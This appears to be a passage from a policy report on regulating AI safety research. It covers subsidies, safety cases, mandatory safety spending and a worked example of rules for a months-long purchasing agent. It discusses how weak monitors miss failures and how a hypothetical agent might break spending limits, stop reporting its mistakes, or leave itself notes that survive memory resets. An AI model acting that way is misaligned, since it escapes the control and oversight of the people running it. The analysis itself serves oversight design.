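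A regulator could create something similar for a particular claim. If a year-long trial showed that a tutoring model improved pupils' results, for example, the regulator could stop rivals from relying on that trial for two years. This would be a bad way to reward safety research, because if a developer found a reliable way to keep its models honest, the public would want every rival to copy it immediately.

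Subsidies avoid that problem, and they also help when firms neglect slow research out of impatience, which no patent reform can correct. But an AI developer decides how long to study a model, so a subsidy that grew with the length of the study would reward it for working slowly. A government could instead offer a fixed price for a study of a fixed length, such as a year spent observing people who use companion chatbots. The largest developers may lack researchers and computing power more than money, so the same subsidy might achieve more at universities and independent testing organizations, if developers gave them access.

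### Safety cases and declared assumptions

A safety case, the kind of structured argument that self-driving car companies must now describe to California's DMV, addresses the crowding-out problem by letting a developer use evidence that standard tests don't cover. Research on a model's internal workings, records from months of internal use, or a design that makes some failure impossible could all help win approval, so the developer would have a reason to invest in them.

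Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose a requirement that would make such arguments easier to check. Developers would publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one, and outside experts would review the justifications. A claim that an existing model lacks dangerous abilities rests on at least three assumptions:

- The testers have thought of every important way the model could cause harm.
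- A model that fails the test task would also fail at the dangerous task it stands for.
- The testers have drawn out the model's full ability.

Forecasts about future models need seven more assumptions, including that warning signs will appear long enough before the danger for someone to notice. If each of the ten assumptions had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten were true would be about 35%. One false assumption would leave a gap in the argument, which a test score alone would not show, but it would not make a model dangerous.

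Barnett and Thiergart think developers could perhaps justify the first three assumptions for misuse by people, because testers then need only match what a human attacker could find and do. They see no clear way at present to justify them for a model acting on its own. They want development of high-risk systems to stop when the justification is inadequate, so a regulator that applied their proposal strictly might halt much of the work on advanced autonomous models. They would accept that result, but a regulator that would not might settle for weak justifications, and developers would then learn to write standard paragraphs that satisfy reviewers.

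Safety cases are harder to judge than test scores because no two are alike and the developer knows its system better than the reviewer does. The FDA faces a similar difficulty when it negotiates with individual firms over which surrogate to accept. Its public list has more than 200 surrogates but does not describe the evidence for each one, and firms treat anything on the list as acceptable. In 2016 the agency approved eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, because it slightly raised the level of a protein in muscle. Its scientific staff and outside advisers had recommended against approval. Three more drugs for the disease then won approval on the same surrogate. A regulator that accepts one weak safety case could influence other developers in the same way. Outsiders could object more easily if the regulator had to publish its reasons.

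Judging new arguments also takes time and scarce experts. Collins and colleagues report that, for biomarker projects submitted since late 2020, the FDA took a median of 13.4 months to review a first proposal, against a target of three months. An AI developer might release several models in that time. Faced with such a wait, the developer would probably copy a safety case that the regulator had already accepted, even if it had better evidence of a new kind.

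### Required spending on safety research

A government could avoid the measurement problem by requiring developers to spend a minimum amount on safety research, whatever the results. In the two-task example where tested and untested work compete, a reward for passing the test left the developer doing 1.33 units of tested work and only 0.33 of untested work. If the rule also required at least 2.33 units of safety work in total, the developer would do best with 1.67 units of tested work and 0.67 of untested work, the same amount of untested work as before the reward.

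The developer has to do 40% more safety work than the test alone would produce, and half of the increase goes to tested work, which was already growing. The requirement succeeds because each additional unit of tested work is harder than the last, so the developer eventually turns to untested work. If tested work never became harder, the developer could meet the whole requirement with tested work alone.

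This also assumes that developers report their spending honestly. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on research, calls $400 million of it safety research, and must raise that figure to $1 billion. It already spends $350 million on training its models to follow instructions and $250 million on securing its computers. Both make its models safer in some sense, so it could count them as safety research and meet the requirement without starting any new work. An auditor would find it hard to object, because much real safety research also improves the product.

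A strict definition would reduce relabelling but could exclude useful work that nobody foresaw when writing it. A rule could instead charge developers a fee and let an independent body decide which work to fund. Drug firms already pay fees that support the FDA's reviews, and AgencyIQ reports that patient groups want some of that money to go to qualifying biomarkers. In January 2026 the FDA and industry agreed on language about this for the next fee programme, which Congress must renew by September 2027. Developers could not relabel a fee, but outside researchers may be unable to study a company's best models without its help, so the fee would need to come with a right of access.

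### Three rules for an agent that works for months

Suppose a developer is considering an AI agent that would run part of a company's purchasing for six months with little supervision. Customers and the regulator want to know whether it will keep staying within its spending limits and reporting its mistakes. The figures are invented and match the earlier example of a short lead: the agent costs $400 million to build and earns an extra $100 million a month until a rival catches up after six months, and rivals don't have to wait. If the regulator required a six-month trial before any sale, the lead would be gone before sales began, and the developer would not build the agent.

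Under a fixed test, the regulator runs 1,000 copies of the agent on simulated purchasing work for three days and fails it if any copy breaks a rule. If an agent breaks a rule about once in every 1,000 days of work, however long it has been running, the test has a 95% chance of catching it. For this kind of fault, running many copies can replace a long trial, which is impossible when a drug takes years to affect the body. But if the agent starts to misbehave only after 60 days, perhaps because its own notes gradually crowd out its original instructions, the test will miss this however many copies the regulator runs. The developer would work on behaviour in the first three days, and the test would give it no reason to study what happens after 60.

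**A safety case.** The developer has to argue that the agent will behave well for six months. Running the agent internally for three months first would lose the developer half of its lead and $100 million overall. Changing the design would be cheaper. If the developer erased the agent's memory and restarted it every two days, no copy would work for longer than the three days already tested. Suppose this makes the agent less useful, so that it earns $80 million a month, and the review takes two weeks. The developer still gains $40 million. Under the fixed test, it would have gained nothing from this change. However, the reviewer has to notice that an agent can leave itself notes in the customer's files, which would allow the problem to continue after each restart.

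**Provisional approval.** For the first 90 days, the regulator lets the developer sell to only 1,000 customers, half the number it would otherwise have, and requires it to monitor every agent. If agents begin to misbehave after day 60 at the same rate of once in 1,000 days, there will be about one failure a day. A monitor that catches half of these failures has a 97% chance of catching at least one in the first week, when about seven will occur. The developer would invest in making agents behave well over long periods, because it could lose the remaining sales if an agent failed.

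The developer would have less reason to invest in a good monitor. A monitor that caught only one failure in 20 would have a 22% chance of missing all of the roughly 30 failures that would occur by day 90. The regulator would therefore need to test the monitor too, for example by planting failures and counting how many it caught. Monitoring would also have to continue after the 90-day limit on sales ended, because a fault could first appear in the fifth month.

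| Rule | What the developer would probably do | Gain if all goes well | Evidence about the later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month trial before sale | Not build the agent | None | None |
| Fixed three-day test | Improve behaviour in short tasks | $190m | None, if the fault develops slowly |
| Safety case | Restart the agent every two days | $40m | An argument that the later months will resemble the first days |
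| Provisional approval | Improve long-run behaviour and monitor it | $50m, before the cost of monitoring | Direct, but only after customers have started using the agent |

The ranking by profit depends on the invented figures. If the regulator cut sales to a fifth of their usual level for the first 90 days, the developer would lose $40 million under provisional approval rather than make a profit, and it would drop the project unless it could use a safety case.

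For this agent, provisional approval is probably the best of the three, because most purchasing mistakes are small and a company can correct them. A short safety case could support it by explaining what the monitor would miss. The answer would be different for an agent that worked in a laboratory with dangerous pathogens, where even one failure could be unacceptable. That agent's developer would have to make its safety case before release, even though reviewers would find the case hard to judge.
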